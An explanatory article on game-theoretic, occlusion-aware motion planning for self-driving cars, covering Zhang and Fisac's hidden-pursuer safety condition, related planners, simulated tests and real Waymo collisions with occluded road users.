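# Jaime Fernández Fisac and Zixu Zhang on driving safely past hidden road users

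## Why hidden road users are hard to plan for

A car behind a slow truck on a two-way road cannot see oncoming traffic unless it edges out towards the opposite lane, which puts it in the path of any vehicle that may be coming. A careful human driver drops back a little to see past the truck, moves over gradually, and stays ready to pull back in. A self-driving car needs an explicit rule for how far out it may move, and how fast, before its sensors have shown whether the lane is clear.

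*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) treats a road user who may be hidden from the car as the opponent in a pursuit game, and derives the condition under which the car can still avoid a collision once that road user comes into view. Zixu Zhang wrote his doctorate at Princeton University under Jaime Fernández Fisac, whose Safe Robotics Lab works on safety guarantees for robots that operate around people. The two presented the paper in July 2021 at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems.

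### Sensors, occlusions and reachable sets

The *ego vehicle* is the self-driving car whose motion the planner chooses. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) depend on a clear line of sight. An *occlusion* occurs when a building, a hill or another vehicle blocks that line. The *field of view* is the region in which the ego vehicle can determine for certain whether another road user is present. In Zhang and Fisac's simple model, a point y lies in the field of view of a sensor at position p with range r if ‖p − y‖ ≤ r and the straight line from p to y crosses no obstacle. The field of view changes as the ego vehicle and the traffic around it move.

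Planning around someone who may be out of sight requires a bound on where that person could appear. The *forward reachable set* provides this bound. It contains every state (position, speed and so on) that a road user could be in at a later time, given limits on speed and acceleration. If a road user's state x changes according to ẋ = f(x, u), where u stands for steering, braking and acceleration, the set at time t contains every x that some permitted choice of u can produce.

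These sets grow quickly. If a hidden car starts from a known point and may travel at any speed from 0 to 15.4 m/s, it could be anywhere along about 35 m of its lane after 2.25 seconds, and anywhere along 77 m after 5 seconds.

The limits on speed and acceleration are part of the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which the designers intend an automated vehicle to work, including their assumptions about other road users. A guarantee based on those limits holds only while other road users stay within them.

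Planners for automated vehicles usually work with a *receding horizon*. They plan several seconds ahead, carry out only the first part of the plan, and then plan again from new sensor data. This matters for hidden road users because a car edging out from behind a truck will have more information about the oncoming lane half a second after making a plan.

### Collisions with road users out of view

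*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions in which another vehicle blocked the view of a driverless car run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo reported one of them to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in October 2023. Its car had hit a passenger car that was hidden by a city bus at an intersection in San Francisco. A crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* appears to describe the same event and dates it to September. According to that report, the Waymo car had stopped fully at a stop sign and moved off while the bus was still clearing the intersection. The passenger car entered on the cross street at the same moment, and the two cars collided in the middle.

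The February 2024 collision was similar. A Waymo car waited at a four-way stop in San Francisco while a large truck came through from the opposite direction. The car then took its turn and struck a cyclist who had been following close behind the truck. Wessling (2024), in *Driverless Waymo AV collides with bicyclist in SF accident*, quotes Waymo as saying that the truck "occluded" the cyclist. The Independent reported minor injuries and a review by police and regulators.

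In the case reported in April 2024, in Phoenix, an SUV stopped in the next lane before an intersection blocked the view of a vehicle turning left across the Waymo car's path. Nyberg and colleagues note that the three reports mention only minor injuries and assign no blame. They add that the human drivers involved also failed to avoid the collisions, so these situations were hard for anyone.

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV stopped in front of it. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. The girl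 reported minor injuries. When the board published its account in March, it had not yet determined a probable cause.

In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo writes that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison concerns the reaction and takes the approach speed as given. NHTSA's question starts earlier. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened its investigation, the agency asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. A planner that reasons about occlusions has to address that question, because it must choose a speed before anyone appears.

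### Weighing what is likely to be there

Before 2021, most research on the problem either weighed hidden traffic by how likely it was or kept the vehicle clear of everywhere hidden traffic could be. The first approach usually uses a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The true state of the road includes vehicles that the sensors cannot detect, so the planner keeps a probability distribution over the possible states, called a belief. It updates the belief with every sensor reading, including a view of empty road. It then picks the action with the best expected result, taking into account what later readings may reveal.

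A POMDP planner has an advantage for the car behind the truck because it can assign a value to the better view the car gets by edging out, even though edging out saves no time in itself. Zhang and Fisac grant that such planners drive less timidly than methods that ignore future observations. But they object that the framework allows actions that have a good expected result and can still end in a collision. They add that researchers have had to simplify the set of possible states considerably to make the computation feasible.

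Nyberg and colleagues point out that planners that solve these problems while driving rely on random samples of the future, which handle rare events badly. For example, if a hidden car appears in one future out of a thousand and the planner samples a hundred futures, then about nine times in ten none of them will include the car (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). The planner would then plan as though the road were clear. Deliberately oversampling the dangerous cases helps, but it doesn't prove that the car can avoid them.

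### Avoiding everywhere a hidden car could be

Set-based methods compute a region that contains every state a hidden road user could reach, regardless of how likely each state is, and accept only trajectories that stay out of that region. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) take this approach in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, where they aim to "ensure safety first and then increase comfort and traffic flow". In their view, an automated vehicle should follow its intended trajectory only as long as it can prove that trajectory safe.

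Their method starts from the border of the field of view. In their simulations, the sensor has a range of 50 m in all directions. The planner marks an edge wherever the border crosses a lane on the map, since a vehicle could be just beyond it. Many of these edges don't matter, because the lane never meets the ego vehicle's route, its traffic is driving out of view, or its drivers have to give way. The planner treats the remaining edges as critical. Keeping an irrelevant edge by mistake adds computing time but does not affect safety.

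At each critical edge the planner places one virtual obstacle. Nobody knows its state, so the planner gives it ranges instead of values:

- its position can be anywhere along the edge;
- its heading can deviate by up to 22.5° either way;
- its speed can be anything from zero to 110% of the speed limit.

One such obstacle represents every vehicle that could be there. The planner then bounds where it could go in two ways. The first uses acceleration. After time t, a vehicle with a known starting state lies within ½·a·t² of the point it would have reached at constant velocity, where a is its greatest possible acceleration (10 m/s² in the simulations). The second uses the road, since a car that follows its lane at limited speed can only get so far along it. The planner enlarges both regions to cover the full ranges of position, heading and speed, and keeps their overlap. If the assumed limits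 hold, the overlap includes everywhere the vehicle could reach, though it may also include places it couldn't.

The planner runs its verification every 0.1 seconds. A candidate trajectory consists of 0.1 seconds of intended motion, followed by a *fail-safe manoeuvre* that brings the car to a safe state. If the whole trajectory stays clear of all the predicted regions, the car carries out the intended motion. If it doesn't, the planner shifts the intended acceleration towards the fail-safe manoeuvre and checks again. If every candidate fails, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre verified one step earlier, so it always has a verified manoeuvre available as long as it started with one.

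Planners differ in what they count as a safe state. Some earlier ones guaranteed only *passive safety*, meaning that the car will be at rest if a collision occurs. Zhang and Fisac call this a weak guarantee, because another driver may be unable to avoid the stationary car. Orzechowski and colleagues accept a full stop as safe on an ordinary urban street, but they require a car that is crossing or joining another lane to also leave enough time for the traffic it cuts in front of.

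They tested the method at a simulated T-junction based on a real one in Germany. The ego vehicle approaches from the minor road at a desired speed of 9 m/s to join a major road with a limit of 14 m/s. A container, which they doubled in size to make the case harder, hides one arm of the major road until the car is about 2 m from the lane. Without reasoning about occlusions, the car keeps its speed for 2.1 seconds, then detects another vehicle and brakes as hard as it can. Stopping from 9 m/s takes about 5 m even at 8 m/s², a realistic limit on dry asphalt, so the car brakes too late and only a quick reaction by the other driver could prevent a collision.

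With the virtual obstacle in place, the car slows down before the view opens and comes to a full stop when a vehicle appears. If none appeared, it could merge after slowing to about 2.4 m/s. From that speed, it can stop in about 0.7 m with the gentler braking of 4 m/s² that the planner allows for.

This is good behaviour at a blind junction, and a human driver might well do the same. But the simulations assume perfect perception, and the method doesn't use earlier observations that could help it. When a passing vehicle briefly blocks the view of a lane that the car has just seen to be empty, the planner treats the lane as if it had never been visible. Later work fixed some of this. Zhang and Fisac describe one method that uses earlier observations to narrow the possible speeds of a hidden car, and another that uses road layout and traffic rules to narrow its possible movements. Both shrink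 the region that the ego vehicle has to avoid, but neither changes the test that a trajectory must pass.

### One escape for every possible car

To pass that test, a car needs a single escape that works against every possible hidden car. At the T-junction such an escape exists, because a car that stops short of the major road is out of everybody's way. Elsewhere there may be none. Suppose a car is approaching a blind crossing and can no longer stop before it. If it brakes hard, it arrives late, which avoids a hidden car that is about to pass through but not one that is a moment further away. If it accelerates, it arrives early, which avoids the second car but not the first. Because neither escape works against both, a set-based planner never lets the ego vehicle get into that position.

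But a given hidden car cannot be in both places. If it comes into view early enough, the ego vehicle can choose an escape that works for the car's actual position. A set-based method requires a single ego trajectory that avoids a collision for every possible motion of the hidden car. A weaker requirement is that the ego vehicle can avoid a collision whatever the hidden car does, by choosing its response as the car moves.

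Orzechowski and colleagues' planner responds to new sensor data by replanning ten times a second, but it cannot take future observations into account when it checks whether a trajectory is safe. Zhang and Fisac find the same limitation in planners built for *active perception*, which means moving to see better. One such planner, designed for overtaking trucks, steered for a wider view of the road, but its safety guarantee still required the car to avoid the entire forward reachable set.

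Without the requirement for a single escape, safety depends on the ego vehicle detecting the hidden car while it can still avoid a collision. Zhang and Fisac use the pursuit game to work out how early that must be.

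## The game against a hidden pursuer

### The rules

Zhang and Fisac's game is a zero-sum game between the ego vehicle, which is the evader, and a *hidden pursuer*, a road user who may exist somewhere outside the ego vehicle's view. The pursuer tries to cause a collision, and the ego vehicle tries to avoid one.

The pursuer can start in any state in a set H₀, which contains every state in which the ego vehicle could not currently see it. Both players move within the limits of the operational design domain. Each must also avoid obstacles, Oₑ(t) for the ego vehicle and Oₚ(t) for the pursuer, which may move over time. The two sets can differ, for example when the ego vehicle has to avoid an area where another hidden car could be but the pursuer may drive through it.

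The pursuer wins if the two vehicles collide or if the ego vehicle hits an obstacle. The ego vehicle wins if the pursuer hits an obstacle first or if the game ends without a collision. Zhang and Fisac often let the game run forever, in which case the ego vehicle wins by staying safe indefinitely.

The pursuer always knows the state of both vehicles. The ego vehicle knows only its own state until the pursuer enters its field of view, and from then on it knows both.

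Game theorists have standard names for these two situations. In an *open-loop* game, the players fix their actions in advance, which Gupta and Fridovich-Keil (2023) compare to playing "blindfolded" in *Game-theoretic Occlusion-Aware Motion Planning*. In a *closed-loop* game, each player chooses every action in response to the current state. Gupta and Fridovich-Keil point out that neither suits a car behind a truck. A closed-loop model would assume the car can see through the truck, and an open-loop model would assume it can't use what it sees after pulling out. Zhang and Fisac therefore use an open-loop game until detection and a closed-loop game afterwards. In their version, only the ego vehicle plays blindfolded, and it doesn't know where the pursuer started.

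### Why the hidden driver is an adversary

Treating a hidden driver as a pursuer is a way to check every possible motion at once. The pursuer knows everything and always picks the worst permitted motion, whereas a real driver hidden behind a truck doesn't want to hit anyone and usually can't see the ego vehicle. If the pursuer can't force a collision, the ego vehicle can avoid one whatever permitted motion the real driver makes, whether that driver is distracted, in a hurry or unlucky.

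Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) call the opponent a "virtual" adversary in *Human-AI Safety*, which extends this kind of analysis to generative AI. They stress that it is a worst-case model with no statistical calibration, so it can't be used to estimate how often people behave that way. Engineers also model things without motives as opponents. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) do this in *The Safety Filter*, a survey of methods that override a robot's unsafe actions. They group wind, motor wear and modelling errors as a disturbance, which they treat in worst-case analysis as an opponent trying to make the robot fail.

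The pursuer still has to stay within the limits of the operational design domain, so how pessimistic the analysis is depends on those limits. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that very broad limits often make a robot overcautious even in ordinary encounters. Narrower limits let it move more freely, but the guarantee covers fewer cases.

### After detection: the capture basin

How early the ego vehicle must detect the pursuer depends on what it can do afterwards. Zhang and Fisac therefore solve the game backwards, starting with the closed-loop phase. That phase is a pursuit game of the kind the mathematician Rufus Isaacs studied at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s.

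The game's solution is a set of joint states called the *capture basin*, B(t). A pair of states (xₑ, xₚ), one for each vehicle, belongs to B(t) if the pursuer has a strategy that leads to a collision whatever the ego vehicle does. The ego vehicle may hit either the pursuer or an obstacle, but the pursuer must not hit an obstacle before then. The pursuer's strategy may respond to what the ego vehicle has done so far, but not to what it will do later.

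Two vehicles can be in the capture basin before they touch. At 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 m to stop. If another car is stopped 5 m ahead on a road too narrow to swerve, a collision is already unavoidable.

Isaacs found a way to compute such sets. As Hsu and colleagues explain, he showed that a game with a yes-or-no outcome can be replaced by one about a quantity. Here the quantity is the smallest gap that ever occurs between the two vehicles. The pursuer tries to make it as small as possible and the ego vehicle tries to make it as large as possible. Let g(x) be the gap in joint state x, with a negative value when the vehicles overlap. If time runs in steps, the value of a state at step k is

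V_k(x) = min { g(x), max_u min_d V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) },

where u is the ego vehicle's action, d is the pursuer's, and f gives the next joint state. The calculation starts at the end of the game and works back. V is the smallest gap the ego vehicle will have to accept if both sides play perfectly. Leaving obstacles aside, the capture basin consists of the states where V is negative. The exact calculation is too slow for most driving situations, so the planner built on the theory uses approximations.

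The capture basin is smaller than a set-based method would suggest, because the ego vehicle can react. For example, suppose the ego vehicle is too close to stop and can only swerve left or right. A hidden car is either at L, on the left, or at R, on the right.

| | Car at L | Car at R |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | collision | safe |
| Swerve right | safe | collision |

Each row contains a collision, so a set-based method finds no safe trajectory. A driver who sees which car is there can still escape, because each column contains a safe manoeuvre. Hsu and colleagues use the term "eyes-closed" for fallback plans that ignore later observations.

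The escape works only if the ego vehicle can see the car before it has to start swerving. Otherwise, it must again choose a row.

### Before detection: a trajectory fixed in advance

In the open-loop phase, the pursuer tries to enter the capture basin unseen. If it succeeds, seeing it no longer helps the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle sees the pursuer before it enters the basin, the game moves to the closed-loop phase, where the ego vehicle has a strategy that avoids a collision.

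Until then, Zhang and Fisac have the ego vehicle follow a trajectory fixed in advance. This may look like the same inflexibility that causes trouble in the L/R case, but here it costs nothing. Before detection, the ego vehicle learns only one thing about the pursuer, which is that it hasn't appeared yet. Suppose the ego vehicle used a cleverer rule, such as "slow down for a second, and if the road still looks empty, speed up". As long as nothing appears, that rule always produces the same motion, so the ego vehicle could have written the motion down at the start. Once something does appear, the open-loop phase is over and the ego vehicle drops the plan. (The game takes the predicted motion of visible traffic as given, so that traffic brings no surprises either.)

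Choosing between trajectories at random wouldn't help. A guarantee has to hold every time, so each trajectory the ego vehicle might pick would have to be safe by itself.

The pursuer picks its starting state and motion after learning the ego vehicle's trajectory. Giving it this advantage is equivalent to requiring that the trajectory be safe against every possible starting state and motion.

Zhang and Fisac state the result as Proposition 1. The ego vehicle can guarantee its safety if and only if it has a trajectory that avoids all obstacles and meets one further requirement. Whenever a pursuer's motion would bring the two vehicles into the capture basin at some time t, the pursuer must have come into view or hit an obstacle at an earlier time τ. (The printed formula has t in places where the argument needs τ.)

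### The condition for safety

The pursuer could move in infinitely many ways, so a planner cannot check each one. Zhang and Fisac instead turn the requirement into a comparison of two sets.

The *forward hidden set*, H(t), contains every state the pursuer could have reached by time t without being seen or hitting an obstacle. If Z(s) is the ego vehicle's field of view at time s, then

H(t) = { xₚ(t) : xₚ(0) ∈ H₀, and the pursuer stays out of Z(s) and Oₚ(s) for every s from 0 to t }.

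This set is usually smaller than the forward reachable set, because it leaves out every pursuer that the ego vehicle would have seen along the way. For example, if the ego vehicle keeps the gap between two parked trucks in view, no car can get from behind one truck to behind the other without being seen. The set also depends on the ego vehicle's trajectory, which affects what the vehicle can see.

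The *danger zone* is the part of the capture basin that matters for one particular ego state. It contains the pursuer states from which the ego vehicle can no longer be sure of escaping:

D(t; xₑ) = { xₚ : (xₑ, xₚ) ∈ B(t) }.

Theorem 1 combines the two. The ego vehicle can stay safe from a pursuer that starts anywhere in H₀ if and only if it has an obstacle-free trajectory for which

H(t) ∩ D(t; xₑ(t)) = ∅ for all t ≥ 0.

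In words, the pursuer must never be able to reach the danger zone unseen.

The "only if" half means that no planner can improve on the condition under the same assumptions. If no trajectory satisfies it, then whichever trajectory the ego vehicle chooses, some permitted motion of a hidden car leads to a collision that the ego vehicle cannot avoid. A set-based test gives only the "if" half. Any trajectory that stays clear of the whole forward reachable set satisfies Theorem 1, because the ego vehicle can continue along it whatever appears, but the L/R case shows that a trajectory can satisfy the theorem without staying clear of that set.

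The theorem also explains why the careful driver behind the truck drops back before edging out. Edging out gives a better view of the oncoming lane, which shrinks the forward hidden set, but it also puts the car partly in that lane, which enlarges the danger zone. Dropping back first improves the view without enlarging the danger zone. The condition contains no separate reward for looking, but a trajectory that gets its view too late fails to satisfy it.

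### Why the theorem holds

To prove Proposition 1, Zhang and Fisac list everything that can happen once the ego vehicle has fixed its trajectory:

- **The ego vehicle hits an obstacle.** It loses, whatever the pursuer does.
- **The vehicles never enter the capture basin.** The ego vehicle is safe even if it never detects the pursuer, because any collision between them would itself be a state in the basin.
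- **The vehicles enter the basin with no earlier detection, and the pursuer has hit nothing.** The pursuer can now force a collision, even if the ego vehicle sees it a moment later.
- **The pursuer hits an obstacle before they enter the basin.** It has lost, and the rest of its planned motion cannot take place.
- **The ego vehicle detects the pursuer before they enter the basin.** The closed-loop phase begins, and the ego vehicle escapes.

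The ego vehicle therefore wins exactly when its trajectory avoids obstacles and every entry into the basin would come after a detection or after the pursuer had hit an obstacle (Proposition 1).

Theorem 1 then follows from the definitions. If the forward hidden set and the danger zone share a state at some time t, the pursuer could have reached that state unseen and without hitting anything. From there it can force a collision, so the trajectory fails Proposition 1. If the two sets never share a state, any pursuer that reaches the danger zone must be outside the forward hidden set, so either the ego vehicle has seen it or it has hit an obstacle.

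Chung, Isele and colleagues (2026) apply this condition to automated parking, where a pedestrian can step out from between parked cars, in *Exact, Efficient, and Safe Occlusion-Aware Planning Using AH-Polyhedrons*. Before each action, their planner computes every state a hidden pedestrian could be in at the next time step and checks that none lies in the danger zone. In this version, the ego vehicle responds to every sighting with the same backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking. That makes the danger zone easier to compute but larger. In the L/R case, a single prearranged response would fail against one of the two cars.

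### A junction in numbers

This example is invented, but its acceleration limits come from Zhang and Fisac's simulations. The ego vehicle approaches a cross street at 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 4 m/s². The street has a single lane 4 m wide, and cars are 5 m long. Nobody drives faster than 15 m/s, but a hidden car may already be travelling at that speed. The ego vehicle detects a car as soon as the car's front comes into view, and reacts at once.

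The ego vehicle can still stop until its front bumper is 6.25 m from the lane. Up to that point, no car on the cross street can force a collision, so the danger zone is empty no matter how much of the street is hidden.

Just past that point, stopping short of the lane is no longer possible, and the surest escape is to accelerate across. The ego vehicle has to cover the remaining 6.25 m, the 4 m width of the lane and its own length of 5 m, a total of 15.25 m. The time this takes comes from

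10t + ½ × 4 × t² = 15.25,

which gives t ≈ 1.22 s. In that time a hidden car can travel 15 × 1.22 ≈ 18.4 m. The ego vehicle must therefore know that the cross street is empty for about 18.4 m from its own path. (If a fast car were very close, the ego vehicle could sometimes brake and let it pass first. The calculation ignores that escape, so 18.4 m is slightly cautious.)

One check at this point is enough. As the ego vehicle crosses, it needs less time to finish, so the far edge of the danger zone moves towards the vehicle's path at 15 m/s. A hidden car cannot approach faster than that, so a car that starts outside the danger zone cannot enter it.

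Suppose a building stands on the corner, 4 m to the side of the ego vehicle's sensor and 2 m back from the lane. When the sensor, at the front bumper, is 6.25 m from the lane, the ego vehicle sees less than 8 m along the middle of the cross street. That is far short of 18.4 m, so the vehicle has to slow down earlier.

At 5 m/s the vehicle can stop within about 1.6 m, so it can delay the decision until its sensor has passed the corner and the view has opened up. Accelerating across from there takes longer, about 1.37 s, so it needs a slightly longer empty stretch, 20.5 m. Slowing down is still worthwhile because the vehicle can decide from a place with a much better view.

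The requirement is much stricter for a planner that must approve the whole crossing 20 m before the lane, using only its current view. Even if the ego vehicle accelerates immediately, it takes 1.25 s to reach the speed limit and another 0.89 s to clear the lane. A hidden car can travel about 32.1 m in that time. If the ego vehicle instead holds 10 m/s until the last point where it could stop and then accelerates, the hidden car can travel 39.0 m. From 20 m back, the building on the corner limits the ego vehicle's view to about 5 m.

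This comparison doesn't apply to every set-based method. Orzechowski and colleagues' planner would also keep approaching from 20 m, because the ego vehicle can still stop, but the planner couldn't assume that the view would improve. Under Theorem 1, a planner can include the crossing in its plan from the start if the ego vehicle will see enough of the street while it can still stop.

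## The planner and its three simulated tests

A planner cannot apply Theorem 1 directly. The theorem covers all future time, whereas a planner plans only a few seconds ahead, and the exact capture basin takes too long to compute while driving. Zhang and Fisac therefore replace the forward hidden set and the danger zone with larger sets that are easier to compute. If the larger sets never overlap, the exact ones can't overlap either.

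### A safe place to escape to

Zhang and Fisac require every escape to end in an *invariant safe set*, written Ω, because an escape that avoids a collision for five seconds could still end in the path of a truck. In any state in Ω, the ego vehicle is clear of obstacles, no hidden pursuer can force a collision, and a known strategy keeps the vehicle inside Ω from then on, whatever other road users do. The planner therefore only has to find a way into Ω within a few seconds.

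In the simulations, the ego vehicle counts as safe when it is entirely within one lane with the correct direction of travel and is either stopped or keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The safe distance is the smallest gap that prevents a collision if both vehicles brake as hard as they can. For example, a car at 20 m/s behind a truck at 12 m/s needs a gap of 20²/16 − 12²/16 = 16 m if both can brake at 8 m/s².

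A car that has stopped in a junction or in the oncoming lane is not in Ω. Both positions would satisfy passive safety, because the car is at rest. However, this version of Ω covers only traffic ahead, so safety still depends on the drivers behind keeping their distance.

### A danger zone from a few escapes

With Ω as the target, the closed-loop phase becomes a game that the ego vehicle wins if it reaches Ω by time T without a collision. This is harder to win than the original game, because a vehicle that could avoid the pursuer forever but never reach Ω now loses. The new danger zone therefore contains the exact one, plus some pursuer states in which the ego vehicle could have avoided a collision.

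This game is still hard to solve in general, so the planner tries a short list of candidate escapes, such as full braking and full acceleration. It keeps the candidates that reach Ω in time and avoid all known obstacles. For each one, it works out the set D̄ᵢ of pursuer states from which some permitted motion would hit the ego vehicle during that escape. The estimated danger zone is the overlap of these sets:

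D̄₁ ∩ D̄₂ ∩ … ∩ D̄ₙ.

A hidden car is dangerous only if it could make every escape on the list unsafe. In the L/R case, no car could make both swerves unsafe, so the estimated danger zone is empty. Adding another escape to the list can shrink the zone but never enlarge it.

The estimate can still be too large, because the list may omit the only manoeuvre that would have worked and because each candidate is a fixed trajectory. The planner can choose an escape based on where the other car is when it appears, but the calculation does not account for adjustments the ego vehicle could make after that.

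The planner also overestimates the forward hidden set. Sensor data arrives at intervals, and the planner checks the next waypoint using only the data received so far. The set therefore includes cars that the ego vehicle would detect on the way there.

For the simulations, Zhang and Fisac approximate the hidden set by limiting how fast a hidden car could be going, based on the length of the hidden stretch and what the ego vehicle has already seen. If the ego vehicle has watched both ends of a 20 m hidden stretch for a long time, any car still inside must have been almost stationary at some point. If its maximum acceleration is 4 m/s², it can't come out faster than about √(2 × 4 × 20) ≈ 12.6 m/s.

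With these approximations, the "if" half of Theorem 1 still holds but the "only if" half does not, so the planner may reject a safe trajectory because it fails the test.

### One cycle of the planner

Zhang and Fisac's Algorithm 1 has an open-loop mode for normal driving and a closed-loop mode for escapes. The ego vehicle starts inside Ω, in open-loop mode. At each time step, the planner does the following:

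1. **Sense.** It detects obstacles, estimates the ego vehicle's state and works out the current field of view.
2. **Update the hidden set.** It removes the states that the ego vehicle can now see to be empty, and adds those that a hidden car could have reached since the last step.
3. **Plan.** If a new plan is due, it searches for a trajectory several seconds long.
4. **Check the next waypoint.** It tests whether the updated hidden set overlaps the danger zone there.
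5. **Move.** If the waypoint passes, the vehicle drives to it. If not, the planner switches to closed-loop mode and starts an escape.

In closed-loop mode, the planner continues the escape until the vehicle reaches Ω. It then returns to open-loop mode and makes a new plan.

The search in step 3 needs a forecast of what the ego vehicle will be able to see, which the planner makes from a prebuilt three-dimensional map and the predicted positions of visible traffic. The forecast can be wrong, for example if a parked van isn't on the map. But the check in step 4 uses the actual view, so the planner would discover the error before driving to the next waypoint. Zhang and Fisac conclude that an escape still exists at that point, because the vehicle's present position passed the same check one step earlier. In their account, a poor forecast leads to slower driving and more frequent escapes, but not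 to collisions.

In a simulation by Nyberg and colleagues, a car approaches a crest at about 14 m/s while its view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. One version of their planner checks for hidden vehicles but doesn't anticipate the shrinking view. It drives normally for two seconds and then brakes hard, whether or not anything is behind the crest. If the road turns out to be clear, it accelerates rapidly until the safety check stops it again. A version that anticipates the view slows down early and never needs emergency braking. Both versions can stop in time for a stationary vehicle.

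But the claim that a wrong forecast never affects safety needs a further condition. If the hidden car has come into view, the ego vehicle can pick the escape that works. If no car has appeared, it needs a single escape that works against every car that could still be there, and the overlap test doesn't ensure that one exists.

The L/R case shows why checking only the next waypoint is not enough. Suppose the planner expects the view to open before the ego vehicle has to swerve. The present position passes the check because its danger zone is empty. If the view then stays blocked, the ego vehicle has to swerve without knowing which side is clear. Theorem 1 excludes this situation because its condition applies to the whole trajectory, including the moment when it becomes too late to swerve.

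A planner can close this gap by never forecasting more visibility than the vehicle will have, or by requiring a fallback that works even if nothing comes into view. Nyberg and colleagues' planner takes the second approach, requiring a single fallback that avoids everywhere a hidden road user could be. The gap doesn't arise when braking alone is enough, as at a blind summit or while a car can still stop before a junction.

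### Looking without a reward for looking

The planner uses A*, a standard method for finding the best path through a network, to search a grid of positions 0.25 m apart. It picks the trajectory that takes the ego vehicle furthest along the road by the end of the horizon, and its objective has no term that rewards seeing more. While searching, it assumes that no hidden road user will appear.

The vehicle still moves to get a better view, because the view determines which waypoints pass the safety check. At each waypoint, the planner forecasts what the vehicle will see and removes that region from the hidden set. A good view early in the trajectory makes more waypoints available later, including some further along the road.

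A car behind a truck can see much more of the oncoming lane by dropping back and moving left within its own lane. Suppose the truck is 2.5 m wide, the lanes are 3.5 m wide, and the car's sensor is directly behind the middle of the truck. The sensor can see the middle of the oncoming lane up to 28 m ahead from 10 m behind the truck, and up to 56 m ahead from 20 m behind. If the car also moves 0.75 m to the left, which a car 1.8 m wide can do without leaving its lane, the sensor can see 110 m ahead.

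Dropping back reduces progress at first, so the planner chooses it only if the horizon is long enough to include the overtaking that it makes possible. With a horizon of two or three seconds, the planner would count only the lost progress and stay close behind the truck.

The assumption that nobody will appear affects only which trajectory the planner prefers. The safety check covers the case where someone does appear. Zhang and Fisac note that a planner could instead use a probability of meeting hidden traffic without affecting the guarantee.

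Some earlier planners for active perception rewarded visibility directly. *OA-MPC* (Firoozi, Mir and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot planner that, like Zhang and Fisac's, gains visibility indirectly. The robot keeps a minimum distance from everywhere a hidden person could be, which tends to improve its view around corners. With an indirect method, the designer doesn't have to decide how much progress a better view is worth, but the vehicle won't look anywhere unless looking helps it get further within the planning horizon.

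### The blind summit

Zhang and Fisac tested the planner in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In all three scenarios, vehicles can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 4 m/s², the waypoints are 0.5 s apart, and the planner replans at every step. They compared their planner with a baseline that avoids the whole forward reachable set of hidden traffic over its planning horizon.

In the first scenario, the ego vehicle approaches a hill at 30 m/s. The slope is 7.2° and rises 10 m, so it is about 80 m long. The planner plans ten steps, or 5 s, ahead. In the worst case, an obstacle is standing still just out of sight, so the car must be able to stop before reaching it. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 56.25 m to stop from 30 m/s. If only 30 m of road is visible, it must have slowed to about 21.9 m/s.

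The ego vehicle drove faster over the summit with the new planner than with the baseline, probably because the baseline's whole plan has to be clear based only on what the car can see now. At a constant 30 m/s, a five-second plan covers 150 m, far more than the car needs to stop. The new planner can allow for the car seeing more road as it climbs, as long as the car can still stop within the part it sees. Zhang and Fisac plot speed against distance for both planners but don't state how much time the new one saves.

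### The T-junction

In the second scenario, the ego vehicle is 60 m from a T-junction where parked trucks hide part of the oncoming traffic. The speed limit is 15 m/s for everyone, and the planner plans six steps (3 s) ahead. If the ego vehicle stays in its lane, the best escape is always either full braking or full acceleration, so the two candidates give the exact answer.

In one run, the ego vehicle slows down and then holds its speed as it approaches the junction. After 52 m, it can barely stop before the junction by braking at 8 m/s², so its speed is at most about 11 m/s. By then it has detected the other car, which is outside the danger zone. The ego vehicle accelerates fully and passes through.

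In the other run, the hidden car comes into view earlier, when the ego vehicle has driven 45 m. Accelerating would now bring the other car into the danger zone. The ego vehicle has 15 m left, enough to stop from any speed within the limit, and it stops before the junction. When the other car is about to leave the junction, the ego vehicle starts to creep in, and it accelerates once the way is clear.

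In the two runs, the ego vehicle chooses different escapes for different cars, as it should under the theory. The baseline always freezes before the junction because its estimate of where a hidden car could be keeps growing over the planning horizon. A hidden car moving at 15 m/s could travel 45 m in 3 s.

Not every set-based method freezes as this baseline did. The 2018 planner by Orzechowski and colleagues could get through its own T-junction when no other car appeared. It also crossed a junction where a house hid the traffic from the right, although it had to slow down a lot. That planner commits to only 0.1 s of motion at a time, so it can keep approaching until the view opens. The junctions differ in layout and speed, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the baseline froze partly because it had to keep a full three-second plan clear.

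### Overtaking a truck

The third scenario takes place on a long undivided road with a speed limit of 20 m/s. The ego vehicle starts 10 m behind a truck, and both are travelling at 12 m/s. The planning horizon is fifteen steps, or 7.5 s. The two candidate escapes are the shortest trajectories to safe positions behind and in front of the truck.

In the first run, the ego vehicle slows down to increase its gap to the truck and see more of the oncoming lane. It then changes lanes, accelerates briefly, and holds a constant speed while it observes the lane in front of the truck. Meanwhile, it can still drop back behind the truck if an oncoming car appears. Once it confirms that it can merge in front, it accelerates and completes the manoeuvre. An oncoming car comes into view but never enters the danger zone.

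In the second run, the oncoming car appears earlier. The ego vehicle again begins by moving towards the opposite lane. When it detects the car, it immediately slows down and merges back behind the truck.

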